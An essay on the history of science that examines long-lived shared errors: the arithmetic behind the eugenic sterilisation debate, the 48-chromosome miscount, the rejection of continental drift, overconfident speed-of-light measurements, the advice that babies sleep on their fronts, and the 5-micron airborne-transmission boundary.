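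In 1930s Britain, the biologist Lancelot Hogben attacked Fisher's work as simplistic. Hogben's friend Lionel Penrose, who had trained in psychology and medicine, argued in a 1934 essay that even people with a hereditary susceptibility to tuberculosis would not develop it without exposure to the infection, so improving their surroundings would do more good than sterilising them. Penrose worked from 1931 at an institution for the mentally disabled in Colchester. The survey he published there in 1938 concluded that mental deficiency, the official British term for a range of intellectual disabilities, had many different causes, some genetic and some environmental.

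Penrose's survey differed from most earlier criticism because he had examined disabled people and could say something about why they were disabled. Morgan, Lippmann and Gilman had shown that the eugenicists' evidence was bad, but not that their conclusion was false. Morgan thought it sensible to improve social conditions first and find out how much was left to explain. Someone who believed that the population was deteriorating fast could accept his doubts about the evidence and still think it too risky to wait. By the time of Penrose's survey, Germany's sterilisation law was five years old, and American states had been sterilising people for three decades.

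### How fast could sterilisation work?

Some critics accepted the eugenicists' theory of heredity and examined its consequences. In 1917 the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett calculated how long it would take to eliminate feeble-mindedness by preventing every feeble-minded person from having children. He consulted the mathematician G. H. Hardy and assumed, as most geneticists then did, that the condition was recessive.

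The calculation needs only the frequency of the harmful version of the gene, q, which is its share of all copies of the gene in the population. If people choose partners without regard to the condition, a child has a chance q of receiving the harmful version from each parent. The incidence of the condition is then q², and the proportion of healthy carriers is 2q(1 − q). With an incidence of 1 in 100, q is 0.1 and 18% of people are carriers, so there are 18 carriers for every affected person.

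Now suppose that no affected person has children. All the parents of the next generation come from the unaffected, who make up 1 − q² of the population. Half the genes that carriers pass on are harmful, so the new frequency is q(1 − q) divided by 1 − q², which simplifies to q/(1 + q). Repeating this step for n generations gives

q / (1 + nq)

Put another way, 1/q goes up by one in each generation. At an incidence of 1 in 100, 1/q is 10. At 1 in 1,000 it is about 32, so getting there takes 22 generations. At 1 in 10,000 it is 100, which takes another 68, and at 1 in 100,000 it is about 316, which takes another 216. (Aylward and McGuire (2025), in *Defective data*, give the same numbers of generations but misprint the last incidence as 1 in "1000,000".)

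Progress slows because sterilisation stops only affected people from passing on the gene, and they have a smaller share of its copies as the condition becomes rarer.

| Incidence at the start | Harmful copies found in affected people | Fall in incidence after one generation | Generations for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 17.4% | 22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.2% | 6.0% | 68 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2.0% | 216 |

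Punnett estimated that 3 people per 1,000 were feeble-minded. He concluded that reducing this to 1 in 100,000 would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years. (The formula gives nearly 300 generations.) Opponents of sterilisation eagerly used his figures, and the Central Association for Mental Welfare, which worked on the care of the mentally disabled, put them in its pamphlets.

Fisher replied in 1924 to Punnett, who had asked how many generations a tenfold fall would take. He did not dispute the arithmetic, but asked how much each generation would gain. If the incidence starts at 1 in 100, the frequency of the gene drops from 0.1 to 0.0909 in one generation, and the incidence drops by 17.4%. After three generations, the incidence is down by about 41%. A government that was paying for asylums might find a saving of a sixth within one generation very attractive, even if the last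 cases would take thousands of years to disappear.

The 17.4% figure depends heavily on the starting rate. If Fisher had started with 3 per 1,000, the fall in the first generation would have been about 10%.

Fisher also thought that Punnett's assumptions were too pessimistic. People usually marry within their own social class, and he believed that the feeble-minded sank to the lowest class, where they were likely to have children with one another. This would concentrate the gene in fewer families and put more of its copies in affected people, where sterilisation could remove them. In an extreme case, if the gene existed only in a tenth of the population that never married outside itself, an overall incidence of 1 in 100 would mean 1 in 10 within this group. The same formula would then give a 42% fall in incidence in one generation.

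### Why the Eugenics Society dropped the number

The Eugenics Society reprinted thousands of copies of Fisher's article. Its president, Sir Bernard Mallet, asked him for a longer version to impress doctors, "something technical and rather difficult to understand", preferably with a formula or two. Fisher never wrote it, but in the summer of 1930 the society made his estimate central to the pamphlet that launched its campaign for a sterilisation law. That July, senior members told readers of *The Lancet* that the fall would be 17% even on the most unfavourable assumptions.

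Doctors who worked in institutions did not believe Fisher's figure. Frank Gill, the superintendent of a Lancashire institution, had written that very few parents of its 2,500 inmates were certifiable. Alfred Tredgold, a psychiatrist who chaired the medical committee of the Central Association for Mental Welfare, estimated that only about 5% of people certified as mentally deficient had parents who were also certified. Sterilising the certified could therefore reduce the next generation's cases by 5% at most, and by less if the operation was voluntary. Tredgold called Fisher's figure an "absurdity".

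Tredgold's observation can be used to test the theory. If the condition is recessive, affects 1 person in 100, and affected people choose partners at random and have as many children as anyone else, then 19% of affected people should have at least one affected parent. Tredgold saw about 5%. Marriage within classes, which Fisher pointed out, widens the gap, because it raises the expected share to 53% in the extreme case above.

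The comparison isn't entirely fair to Fisher, because many affected parents may never have come to a doctor's attention. But they would have had to be identified before anyone could sterilise them. Affected people may also have had fewer children than average, especially if they spent their adult lives in institutions, and sterilisation would then have had less effect.

By October 1930, Fisher observed that most of the committee running the campaign would be afraid to mention a result they had all been happy to quote two months earlier. Carlos Blacker, the society's general secretary, had learned that Fisher meant the 17% figure only as an academic correction to the way people were using Punnett's article. Blacker could not find out what figure Fisher would defend as achievable in practice. Mallet told Fisher that the 17% figure was the main division between the society and the Central Association,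 which might well support sterilisation if the society dropped the figure. The next edition of the pamphlet omitted it.

The critics won this argument, but the campaign continued without the number. After Parliament rejected its bill in 1931, the society began to emphasise fairness, arguing that people who could pay could already be sterilised privately and that the poor deserved the same choice. Aylward and McGuire describe how it used the stories of disabled people who had written to ask for the operation. One man had deformed hands and feet, and his sixth child had almost the same condition. Several members of the society's council paid for his operation themselves. The fairness argument did not depend on how quickly sterilisation would change the population, so Tredgold's 5% figure did not refute it.

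### Did eugenicists get the genetics wrong?

In "Did Eugenics Rest on an Elementary Mistake?", an essay in Paul's *The Politics of Heredity*, Paul and Spencer argue that geneticists supported eugenics even though they knew about healthy carriers and understood the arithmetic involved.

Punnett's own paper is good evidence for their view. He was a committed eugenicist, and despite the 8,000-year figure he still called a world without the feeble-minded a "most desirable goal" and proposed to find the healthy carriers and restrict their reproduction as well. He had some hope of finding them because he suspected that the gene might not be fully recessive, so carriers might show slight signs of it. Opponents concluded from the same calculation that eugenics was futile, Fisher concluded that it was worthwhile, and Punnett concluded that it should apply to many more people.

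They could all do this because the formula does not measure how much a given reduction is worth. Someone who thought sterilisation did very little harm to a feeble-minded person would welcome a fall of 17%, or even 5%, while someone who thought it a serious wrong would want a much better reason than that. How people judged the number depended on this moral disagreement, which better genetics could not resolve.

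Paul and Spencer's argument is strongest for geneticists. It doesn't follow that legislators, asylum directors or ordinary members of eugenics societies understood carriers. Fisher spent years reviewing genetics books for *The Eugenics Review* because he thought rank-and-file eugenicists knew too little genetics and that this was hurting their cause. Mallet's request for a formula that doctors would struggle to follow also suggests that he wanted them to defer to the mathematics rather than check it.

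Punnett's and Fisher's arithmetic was sound, but both men relied on flawed work by the psychologist Henry Goddard. Punnett had taken the claim that feeble-mindedness was recessive from Edward East, a Harvard geneticist, who had taken it from Goddard. Fisher's optimism about non-random mating relied on Goddard's data, which he had received from Leonard Darwin, Charles Darwin's son and the president of the Eugenics Education Society. Aylward and colleagues report that later researchers found Goddard's work full of confirmation bias, embellishment and fabrication. Pearson's Galton Laboratory had attacked studies by Goddard and other Americans in 1913 and 1914. Years later, Punnett and Fisher were arguing about what followed from a premise that the laboratory had criticised.

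### How much opposition was there?

Allen concludes from this criticism that it is wrong to think nearly everyone in the early twentieth century accepted the eugenicists' conclusions as the latest science. Well-known scientists pointed out the errors at the time. He is surely right that nobody needed modern genetics to see what was wrong with proposing a gene for love of the sea. His evidence also shows that, by the late 1920s, anyone who looked could find leading geneticists who disputed the eugenicists' main claims.

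Those geneticists did not necessarily oppose eugenics, and Heron and Pearson certainly did not. Allen cites Alexander Carr-Saunders's exhaustive 1914 critique of eugenic research, but in 1927 Carr-Saunders was one of the five scientists who asked their fellow geneticists to join the Eugenics Society. Allen also quotes Leonard Darwin's 1916 warning that eugenicists should not seem indifferent to social reform. Ten years later Darwin began drafting the society's sterilisation bill.

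Allen names nine geneticists who published criticism of eugenics after 1925: Morgan, Hermann Muller, Raymond Pearl and Jennings in the United States, J. B. S. Haldane, Hogben, Penrose and Julian Huxley in England, and Otto Mohr in Norway. At least five of them supported some kind of eugenics at some point. Huxley campaigned for sterilisation in the national press. Stone (2001), in *Race in British Eugenics*, lists Jennings among the American advocates of eugenics. Haldane, Hogben and Muller were among the 23 signatories of the 1939 "Geneticists' Manifesto", which opened with the question of how the world's population could most effectively be improved genetically. According to Bodmer and colleagues, the signatories thought that, as far as genetics alone was concerned, the average person could come close to the best individuals then living within a fairly small number of generations.

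This does not make them allies of Davenport. The manifesto called for an equitable economic system, which would have ruled out most of the programmes then in force, and Hogben accused the official movement of snobbery and antisemitism. A year before the manifesto, Haldane had warned in *Heredity and Politics* (1938) that applying "our rather scanty knowledge" too soon would achieve little and discredit his branch of science. Heron had expressed a similar fear for eugenics 25 years before. Both men objected to bad or premature applications, which left room for better ones later.

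A few critics went further than those who wanted a more scientific eugenics, and they are better evidence of opposition to eugenics itself. The anthropologist Franz Boas, whom Allen describes as an opponent from the start, complained in 1916 that eugenicists assumed traits were hereditary and then argued only about how people inherited them. Penrose thought that no group of experts was fit to decide which traits were desirable. While the causes of mental differences were still so obscure, Morgan recommended social reform instead of eliminating people.

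Allen stresses how much of the early doubt stayed private. In 1915 Morgan resigned from a committee of the American Breeders' Association because he thought it was claiming more than it could justify, but he explained this only in a letter to Davenport. In 1923 the president of the Carnegie Institution, which paid for Davenport's work, asked Morgan and other geneticists about the quality of that work, and they told him that most of it was second or third rate. The institution went on funding the Eugenics Record Office until the end of 1939. Allen argues that the public saw prominent geneticists promoting eugenics, heard few objections, and got the impression that geneticists as a whole approved of it.

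Even in the 1930s, scientific societies could be reluctant to speak out. In 1934 a Nazi official defined a Jew as anyone with more than 10% "Jewish blood", a definition with no basis in genetics. E. C. Richardson, a rabbit breeder who belonged to the Genetical Society, proposed that its committee should be free to comment on claims about heredity in the press. Haldane, then the society's president, agreed with him in private but feared that a protest would split the society. The members rejected the proposal by ten votes to five.

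## Which scientific errors lasted for decades across rival laboratories and countries?

Eugenics was partly a political cause, but rival laboratories and countries have also shared long-lived errors that had little to do with politics. For more than thirty years biologists gave the wrong number of human chromosomes, and for even longer most American geologists rejected the idea that continents move.

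### The human chromosome number

Chromosomes are the thread-like bodies in a cell's nucleus that carry its genes. A normal human cell has 46, but from the early 1920s until 1956 textbooks put the number at 48.

Chromosomes are hard to count. They are long, tangled strands most of the time, and become compact enough to count only when the cell divides. In the 1920s, researchers usually looked for dividing cells in thin, stained slices of testis. The chromosomes in these slices were crowded and often overlapped, and the knife could cut one in two. Martin and Lynch (2009), in *Counting Things and People*, describe how some researchers sketched with one hand while adjusting the microscope's focus with the other. According to the magazine Distillations, guesses before 1923 ranged from 8 to 64.

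The Belgian biologist Hans de Winiwarter made the first realistic counts of human chromosomes in 1912, as Ferguson-Smith recounts in *History and evolution of cytogenetics* (2015). He found 47 in men and 48 in women. Theophilus Painter, a zoologist at the University of Texas, then found the Y chromosome that de Winiwarter had missed in men, and by 1923 he had settled on 48 for both sexes. The two rivals disagreed about the Y chromosome but agreed that women had 48, so their dispute was unlikely to expose this shared error.

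Painter won the argument, and Ferguson-Smith counted at least 40 studies that confirmed his count of 48 over the next 33 years. These studies clearly weren't independent, because if they had been, and each had been right only 70% of the time, together they would have multiplied the odds in favour of 48 by about 500 trillion.

Painter himself counted 46 chromosomes, the correct number, in some cells but still decided that the number was 48. Painter (1921), in *The Y-Chromosome in Mammals*, reported counts of 45 to 48 but said that he had found only 46 in the clearest cells. Decades later he remembered this differently, saying that some cells had shown only 46 but that he reported 48 because his best cell had shown 48.

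Other researchers also had evidence that humans have 46 chromosomes. In 1952 the geneticist T. C. Hsu published much clearer pictures of human chromosomes but still reported 48. Tjio and Levan (1956), in *The Chromosome Number of Man*, thought that one of Hsu's best photographs fitted 46 better, as did many published by other researchers. They also reported that in the spring of 1955 Eva Hansen-Melander and two colleagues had repeatedly counted 46 in liver cells from human embryos. Her team put the study aside because they could not find all 48. According to Genetics Unzipped's *The case of the missing human chromosomes*, they were already convinced that Painter was wrong, but Tjio and Levan's account is probably more reliable because they got it from Hansen-Melander within a year of the work.

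A researcher who counted 46 chromosomes could easily go on believing the number was 48, since two might be hidden under others or have been lost when the cell was prepared. Martin and Lynch argue that people who count chromosomes have to make such judgements, because they must decide what is a chromosome and which cell it belongs to. The number they expect can influence these judgements, and so the count. Someone who expects 48 and finds 46 will probably look for two more, but is less likely to recheck a cell in which they found 48.

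The overcount may also have had a physical cause. *Painter karyotype* (Carr, 2020) attributes it to a narrow point in one pair of chromosomes, which made the pair look like two pairs joined end to end. This would explain why people who had never met made the same mistake, but it can't easily explain why Hansen-Melander's team distrusted a count of 46.

Before the 1950s, little depended on the exact number of human chromosomes. It had briefly mattered to race science, because the zoologist Michael Guyer had hinted that white men had more chromosomes than black men. Martin and Lynch say that Painter campaigned for 48 partly to end such suggestions. After that, the number was mainly used in catalogues of species, and 48 was accurate enough for that purpose. As late as 1952, the biologist Leo Sachs announced that "the correct technique has given the correct chromosome number", meaning 48.

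Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, working at Lund in Sweden, used cells they could prepare much more cleanly. They grew lung cells from four human embryos in culture, so they did not have to slice any tissue. They added colchicine, a drug that halts cell division when chromosomes are compact, and waited 12 to 20 hours for halted cells to accumulate. Then they put the cells in a dilute solution for a minute or two, which made them swell and spread their chromosomes apart. They squashed the cells gently, so that the chromosomes lay flat but stayed together. Of 265 dividing cells, 261 had 46 chromosomes.

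Tjio and Levan also discounted counts that didn't fit. They ignored low counts from cells that looked damaged, and suggested that stray chromosomes might explain four doubtful counts of 47 or 48. Earlier researchers had defended 48 with much the same reasoning. But Tjio and Levan had 261 clear cells with 46 chromosomes, so their result hardly depended on how they treated the four doubtful ones.

The new methods would not have been enough without someone willing to believe the result. Hsu and two other researchers had each discovered the effect of the dilute solution by 1952, but Ferguson-Smith notes that all three still got the chromosome number wrong. Soviet scientists had used the treatment in 1934, but it took another 18 years to appear in the West, partly because Stalin was persecuting geneticists. Levan himself had once analysed a cell with 48 chromosomes and assumed it was normal.

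Tjio and Levan would not claim that 46 was the human chromosome number until someone had checked cells from the testis. Charles Ford and John Hamerton did this in the same year and also found 46. According to Martin and Lynch, researchers accepted the new number almost immediately. *Counting human chromosomes before 1960* (2021) describes a slightly slower change, in which some researchers kept counting 48 until they learned to interpret the new preparations. In both accounts, there was almost no resistance.

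### Continental drift

In the early twentieth century, most geologists believed that the continents had always been roughly where they are now. In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. He set out his case in a book three years later.

American geologists were especially united against him. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes, who trained as a geologist, includes their rejection of drift among five past errors in *Why Trust Science?*, which Kuykendall (2022) reviews in *Naomi Oreskes, Why trust science?*

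Wegener had good evidence. The coasts of South America and Africa fit together, and some of their rock formations match. Both continents have fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile of shallow waters that could hardly have crossed an ocean. Glaciers also left scratched rock and debris in India, southern Africa, South America and Australia about 300 million years ago. It is hard to see how ice sheets could have covered such distant places, some of them now tropical, unless the land had once been joined near the South Pole.

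Opponents of continental drift usually explained the fossils by supposing that animals had crossed land bridges that later sank. But geologists already knew that continental rock is lighter than ocean-floor rock, so a bridge of continental size should not have sunk. Land bridges also did not explain the glaciers.

Wegener's case also had real weaknesses. He relied on longitude measurements that implied Greenland was moving west by tens of metres a year, roughly a thousand times the true rate. He also had no plausible mechanism. He suggested that the Earth's rotation and the tidal pull of the sun and moon pushed the continents through the ocean floor. In the 1920s, the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these forces were far too weak.

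A few years later the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed a better mechanism, in which heat from radioactivity might keep the rock beneath the crust slowly circulating, and these currents could carry the continents along. Holmes had no direct evidence for this, but critics could no longer reject continental drift just by saying that Wegener's forces were too weak.

In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), Oreskes argues that American geologists rejected drift mainly because they objected to Wegener's method. They believed that a geologist should collect observations and weigh several hypotheses against them, and they distrusted anyone who began with a grand theory and then looked for support. At the American Association of Petroleum Geologists' 1926 symposium on drift in New York, the palaeontologist Edward Berry accused Wegener of doing this. Oreskes disputes the common explanation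 that geologists rejected drift because it lacked a mechanism, since they had accepted other things, such as the ice ages, before they agreed on what caused them.

Berry's complaint was partly fair, since Wegener did argue like an advocate and some of his evidence was bad. But criticizing Wegener did not explain the glacial evidence. Oreskes's explanation fits the Americans better than it fits Jeffreys, whose objection was based on physics.

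Opinion was more divided elsewhere. The Swiss geologist Émile Argand used continental drift to explain how the Alps and the mountains of Asia had formed, and the Australian Samuel Warren Carey taught it in Tasmania. Its most persistent defender was the South African Alexander du Toit, who travelled to South America in 1923 to compare its rocks with those at home and found close matches. Much of the best evidence was in the southern hemisphere, and most American geologists knew it only from books.

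This diversity probably helped keep the idea of drift alive, because students in some places could learn about it from people who took it seriously. But it did little to change American minds. The Carnegie Institution of Washington, which was also funding Charles Davenport's eugenic research, paid for du Toit's journey and published his results in 1927. American geologists could therefore read the evidence in English, from an American publisher, but most of them kept rejecting drift for three decades or more.

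Physicists then found a new way to work out where rocks had formed. Lava contains iron minerals that line up with the Earth's magnetic field as the lava cools, and they keep that direction afterwards. The field is horizontal at the magnetic equator and vertical at the magnetic poles. If the Earth's field is like that of a simple bar magnet, the angle I at which it dips below the horizontal depends on the latitude L:

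tan I = 2 tan L

A rock whose magnetism dips at 49° therefore formed at a latitude of about 30°, wherever it is today.

In the 1950s, researchers, most of them British, used the magnetism of old rocks to trace where the north magnetic pole had been at different times. European rocks suggested that it had moved a long way. This could have happened without continental drift if the whole outer shell of the Earth had shifted together. But North American rocks gave a path of similar shape, displaced by about 30 degrees of longitude. A single pole could not have followed both paths, and the paths roughly coincided if one imagined the Atlantic closed. Many geologists were still unconvinced, since later heating can change a rock's magnetism.

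Evidence from the sea floor was much harder to dismiss. In the 1950s, ships towing magnetic instruments found long stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism on the floor of the north-east Pacific. In 1962 the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that molten rock rises at mid-ocean ridges, hardens into new floor and moves away on both sides. The next year, Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge combined this with the idea that the Earth's magnetic field sometimes reverses. If both ideas were right, new floor would record the direction of the field as it hardened, and every ridge would have matching stripes on either side. Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper.

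This theory made precise predictions. Other researchers were using radioactivity to date the reversals in lava on land, and they thought the latest had happened about 700,000 years ago. If the floor moves away from a ridge at 4.5 centimetres a year, the boundary left by that reversal should be 31.5 kilometres from the ridge on each side. The positions of the other boundaries can be calculated in the same way from the dates of earlier reversals.

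In 1966 Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published magnetic measurements across a ridge in the South Pacific. The magnetic stripes on its two sides were almost mirror images, and their spacing matched the dates of magnetic reversals found in rocks on land. Both men worked at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory, where many scientists had opposed drift, so they probably did not see the pattern because they hoped to. Within a few years, most earth scientists accepted that continents move.

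Scientists accepted continental drift while still arguing about what moves the continents, which supports Oreskes's view that the lack of a mechanism had not been the decisive reason for rejecting it. She told The New York Review of Books that scientists had rejected the idea and accepted it thirty years later, though acceptance came more than fifty years after Wegener first proposed it.

### The speed of light

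Physicists publish measurements with an estimate of how far off they might be, so later physicists can check whether these estimates were realistic. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) checked the estimates for past measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants. They found that the stated uncertainties were consistently too small, and compared this with the overconfidence psychologists find when people judge their own accuracy.

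Measurements of the speed of light show how this can happen. The speed is exactly 299,792.458 kilometres per second, because physicists have used it to define the metre since 1983. In 1929 the American physicist Raymond Birge began combining the best available measurements of physical constants into a consistent set of values, a process that Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, calls the adjustment of the constants. His figure for the speed of light that year was 299,796, give or take 4, a range that included the true value. In 1941 he changed it to 299,776, again give or take 4, which was too low by more than 16, or about four times the stated uncertainty.

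Birge had good reason to change the figure, because the newer measurements were lower. Between 1928 and 1941, four teams in Germany and the United States published five results for the speed of light, between 299,768 and 299,778 km/s. If each result was uncertain by about 10 km/s, roughly what the experimenters claimed, and the errors were independent, the uncertainty of the average would be 10 divided by the square root of 5, or about 4.5 km/s. But all five results were too low, by between 14 and 24 km/s, so their average was too low.

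Four of the five experiments used similar electronic shutters to chop up the beam of light, so a fault in this technique may have made all four results too low. The fifth used a rotating mirror, and its result was also too low.

The five results were also closer together than expected. They differed from their average by about 4, when errors of 10 should have scattered them more than twice as widely. With only five results, this could be luck. Or physicists may have looked harder for mistakes when they got an unexpected answer and stopped looking once they were close to the accepted one, much as biologists may have done with chromosomes. This would have biased each new result towards the accepted value, and the agreement would have made everyone too confident. We can't tell from the numbers alone whether this happened.

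Around 1950, Louis Essen in England and Erik Bergstrand in Sweden measured the speed of light by different methods, and both got about 299,793 kilometres per second. Particle physicists have often failed to confirm apparent discoveries, so they now usually require a result to be five standard deviations from what they would expect without the new effect. That threshold would be far too strict if they could trust stated uncertainties.

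### Why one error was easier to correct than the other

The biologists who believed that humans have 48 chromosomes made an error of observation. They already agreed with Tjio and Levan that clear slides, on which anyone could count the chromosomes, would settle the question. Once such slides existed, other laboratories could make their own and check the count without changing their idea of good evidence.

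The dispute about drift was largely over what counts as good evidence. Du Toit and his American opponents could examine the same fossils and rocks but disagreed about how much these could prove. More evidence of the same kind was therefore unlikely to persuade the Americans, as the response to du Toit's 1927 book suggests. The magnetic stripes, by contrast, let geologists predict distances on the sea floor from dates measured on land, and even those who distrusted Wegener's way of arguing could see whether the predictions matched the measurements.

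## Which medical errors did health authorities in many countries share?

From the 1950s to the 1980s, childcare experts in several countries told parents to lay babies to sleep on their fronts, which made the babies more likely to die. For most of the twentieth century, health authorities denied that common respiratory infections spread through the air. Doctors also blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, although a bacterial infection causes most of them.

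### Laying babies on their fronts

Sudden infant death syndrome, or SIDS, is the sudden death of a baby under one year old that a full investigation cannot explain. In 1944 Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, noticed that two thirds of the babies who had apparently suffocated were lying face down, although most babies then slept in other positions. A short-lived health campaign advised parents not to lay babies face down. In 1945 Woolley, a paediatrician, found that babies still had enough oxygen when he covered their faces with blankets, but not when he used a rubber sheet. He also objected that the suffocation theory made parents feel guilty.

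*Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 83 books and pamphlets on infant care available in Britain between 1940 and 2002. Until the mid-1950s, nearly all of them recommended that babies sleep on their backs or sides. From 1954 to 1988, a substantial share recommended the front. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended the back in the 1955 edition of his *Baby and Child Care* and the front in 1956. He later argued that babies on their backs were more likely to choke on vomit and might get flattened heads. Many other authors repeated these arguments. Spock was right about head shape, but Gilbert and colleagues found no clear evidence that babies on their backs inhale more vomit.

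Some experts disagreed. In 1966, one author called front sleeping an "American fashion" and warned that babies might suffocate. But neither side had much data. The first study to compare the sleeping positions of babies who had died with those of living babies was published in Britain in 1965, and the second in Northern Ireland in 1970.

Such studies usually report an odds ratio. In the British study, 25% of the babies who died were on their fronts and 20% on their backs, so the odds of front versus back were 1.25. Among the living babies, 11% slept on their fronts and 45% on their backs, which gives odds of 0.24. The odds ratio is 1.25 divided by 0.24, or about 5, whereas a ratio of 1 would mean that position made no difference.

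### How pooling works

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies and gives more weight to the precise ones. Let L be the logarithm of a study's odds ratio, v the variance that chance gives to L, and t² the variance in the true effect from one study to another. The weight of each study is then

w = 1 / (v + t²)

and the pooled result is the sum of all the wL divided by the sum of all the w. A cumulative meta-analysis repeats this calculation each time a new study appears, so it gives the result that a reviewer could have had at each date.

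Suppose two studies each find an odds ratio of 3, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 9.7. Both intervals include 1, so a doctor who read the studies separately might conclude each time that nothing had been proved. If the true effect is the same in both, the pooled interval runs from 1.3 to 6.9, which excludes 1.

Gilbert and colleagues did this for 40 studies of sleeping position. By 1970 there were two studies, and their pooled odds ratio for sleeping on the front rather than the back was 2.93, with an interval from 1.15 to 7.47. The percentages they print for these two studies imply ratios above 5 in both, and it is not clear why the pooled figure is lower. They conclude that a systematic review in 1970 would have revealed the danger at least 15 years earlier.

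That date is somewhat too early. The British researchers did not publish separate figures for front, side and back until 1972, and then only as a chart, so Gilbert and colleagues had to get the numbers from one of the researchers. The same study also compared two different measures, the positions in which coroners recorded dead babies and the usual positions of living ones. In Northern Ireland, Froggatt doubted his own result because it was significant for the babies' usual position but not for the position in which their parents found them. When Gilbert and colleagues compared the front with all other positions together, the pooled result did not become significant until 1986.

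Even so, anyone who had combined the two studies in the early 1970s would have had good reason to stop recommending that babies sleep on their fronts, since the case for it was mostly untested theory. They would have had even better reason to do more research. But no study of sleeping position appeared between 1970 and 1986, although several teams had collected data. The American researcher Bergman may have discouraged others. He reported that 85% of SIDS victims in a large study were on their fronts but claimed, without giving figures for living babies, that this was normal for the community.

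### Why no single study settled it

The table lists five of the studies that Gilbert and colleagues collected. The odds ratios compare the front position with all others and can be calculated from the percentages beside them.

| Place and period | Published | Babies who died, on front | Living babies, on front | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland, 1965–67 | 1970 | 7% | 4% | 1.8 |
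| UK, several areas, 1976–79 | 1988 | 42% | 25% | 2.2 |
| United States, six areas, 1978–79 | 1992 | 81% | 72% | 1.7 |
| Netherlands, 1980–86 | 1989 | 86% | 62% | 3.8 |
| Avon, England, 1987–89 | 1990 | 93% | 58% | 9.6 |

In Northern Ireland, so few babies slept on their fronts that the comparison rested on about ten who died and six who lived. The American study was much larger, with 757 deaths, but nearly all babies there slept on their fronts, so sleeping position differed little between those who died and those who lived.

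Gilbert and colleagues suspect that the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts also made its own effects harder to detect. Families who follow health advice tend to have a lower risk of SIDS for other reasons, such as being better off. These families put babies on their fronts while experts recommended it, which made the position look safer than it was. After the advice changed, such families switched to the back or side, which made the front look worse. The pooled odds ratio for SIDS, comparing front with back sleeping, was 2.95 in studies before the change and 6.91 in studies afterwards, and the real effect may well lie between the two. In three studies from New Zealand and the Netherlands, staff responsible for recommending the front position had also chosen the comparison babies or collected the data.

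By the late 1980s, evidence linking sleeping on the front to sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) came from many countries. The Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping position* (2026) lists studies from the UK, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand, Belgium, France, the Netherlands, Hong Kong and Germany, and a 1991 meta-analysis that found more than twice the risk for babies who slept on their fronts. Governments then began campaigns to put babies on their backs, and SIDS fell by 50–70% in many countries. This fall is the best evidence that the old advice to put babies on their fronts was harmful, because it happened as parents changed how they put babies to sleep.

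To estimate how many babies had died, Gilbert and colleagues assumed that the rate in England and Wales could have been 0.6 per 1,000 births all along, as it was in the year after the campaign. That gave 11,000 extra deaths there from 1974 to 1991. They estimated at least 50,000 in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. The method is crude, as they acknowledge, and the figures are too high if anything else helped to lower the rate around 1991. But even half their estimate would mean that the advice killed tens of thousands of babies.

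The harm varied by country. Finland had a low rate of SIDS and never ran a national campaign. According to *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland*, the country did not formally revise its guidelines until 2000, and its clinics still recommended side sleeping for babies for some years after that.

### Droplets, aerosols and five microns

For centuries, doctors blamed many diseases on miasma, or bad air. In the nineteenth century, researchers found that cholera spreads through water and that mosquitoes carry malaria, so by 1900 the idea of airborne disease seemed old-fashioned. In 1910 Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, published a book arguing that most infections pass by touch or in the visible spray from coughs and sneezes. He admitted that he also had a practical motive, writing that people would not take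 care to avoid contact while they were "firmly convinced that the air is the chief vehicle of infection".

Chapin's main evidence was that people usually catch diseases from those close to them. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, explain that this proves much less than he thought, because both theories predict it. Large drops fall to the ground near the person who coughs them out, and the fine particles in someone's breath are also most concentrated near that person, before they mix with the air of the room.

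Chapin's successors repeated the mistake. Alexander Langmuir, who ran epidemiology at what became the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), worked on a study that reduced crowding in military barracks. He expected more space to reduce illness only if droplets were spreading it, so when illness fell, he took this as support for droplets.

In 1934 the American engineer William Wells worked out that the boundary between drops that fall and drops that float is a diameter of about 100 microns, or a tenth of a millimetre. Larger drops reach the ground before they dry out, while smaller ones dry first and leave a residue that can stay in the air. Yet WHO and CDC guidance put the boundary at 5 microns.

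In still air, a small particle falls at a speed proportional to the square of its diameter. A 5-micron particle takes about 30 minutes to fall 1.5 metres, long enough to drift across a room. A 100-micron particle falls 400 times as fast and lands in four or five seconds. A 10-micron particle can float for several minutes, but anyone who used the 5-micron boundary would conclude that it drops to the floor nearby.

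In *How did we get here*, Randall, Ewing and colleagues (2021) looked for the source of the 5-micron figure by following the citations in WHO and CDC documents back through older works. They often found no citation, and those they did find often led to Wells, whose 1934 papers do not mention 5 microns.

Randall and colleagues think the 5-micron figure came from research on how far particles travel into the lungs. In the 1930s and 1940s, researchers studying workplace dust found that only particles smaller than about 5 microns reach the deepest parts of the lungs, where tuberculosis has to start. In 1962 Wells, Richard Riley and Cretyl Mills showed that tuberculosis is airborne. For two years they piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs, and about three a month became infected. None became infected in a second group, which breathed the same air after ultraviolet light had killed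 the bacteria. For a time, tuberculosis was the only important disease that most experts accepted as airborne. Randall and colleagues suggest that people then confused the particle size that matters for catching tuberculosis with the size that stays in the air.

This explanation is likely, but it is an inference, because they found no document in which anyone makes the switch. It is much more certain that the boundary was wrong, because that follows from the physics.

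### From "NOT airborne" to new terms

Experts were slow to accept that other diseases were airborne, and did so one disease at a time. They did not widely agree that measles and chickenpox were airborne until the 1980s, after people had caught them without being in the same room as the patient. Jimenez and colleagues point out that nobody demanded comparable proof for droplets. A review from around the start of the Covid-19 pandemic found no direct evidence that large droplets were the route of transmission for any disease.

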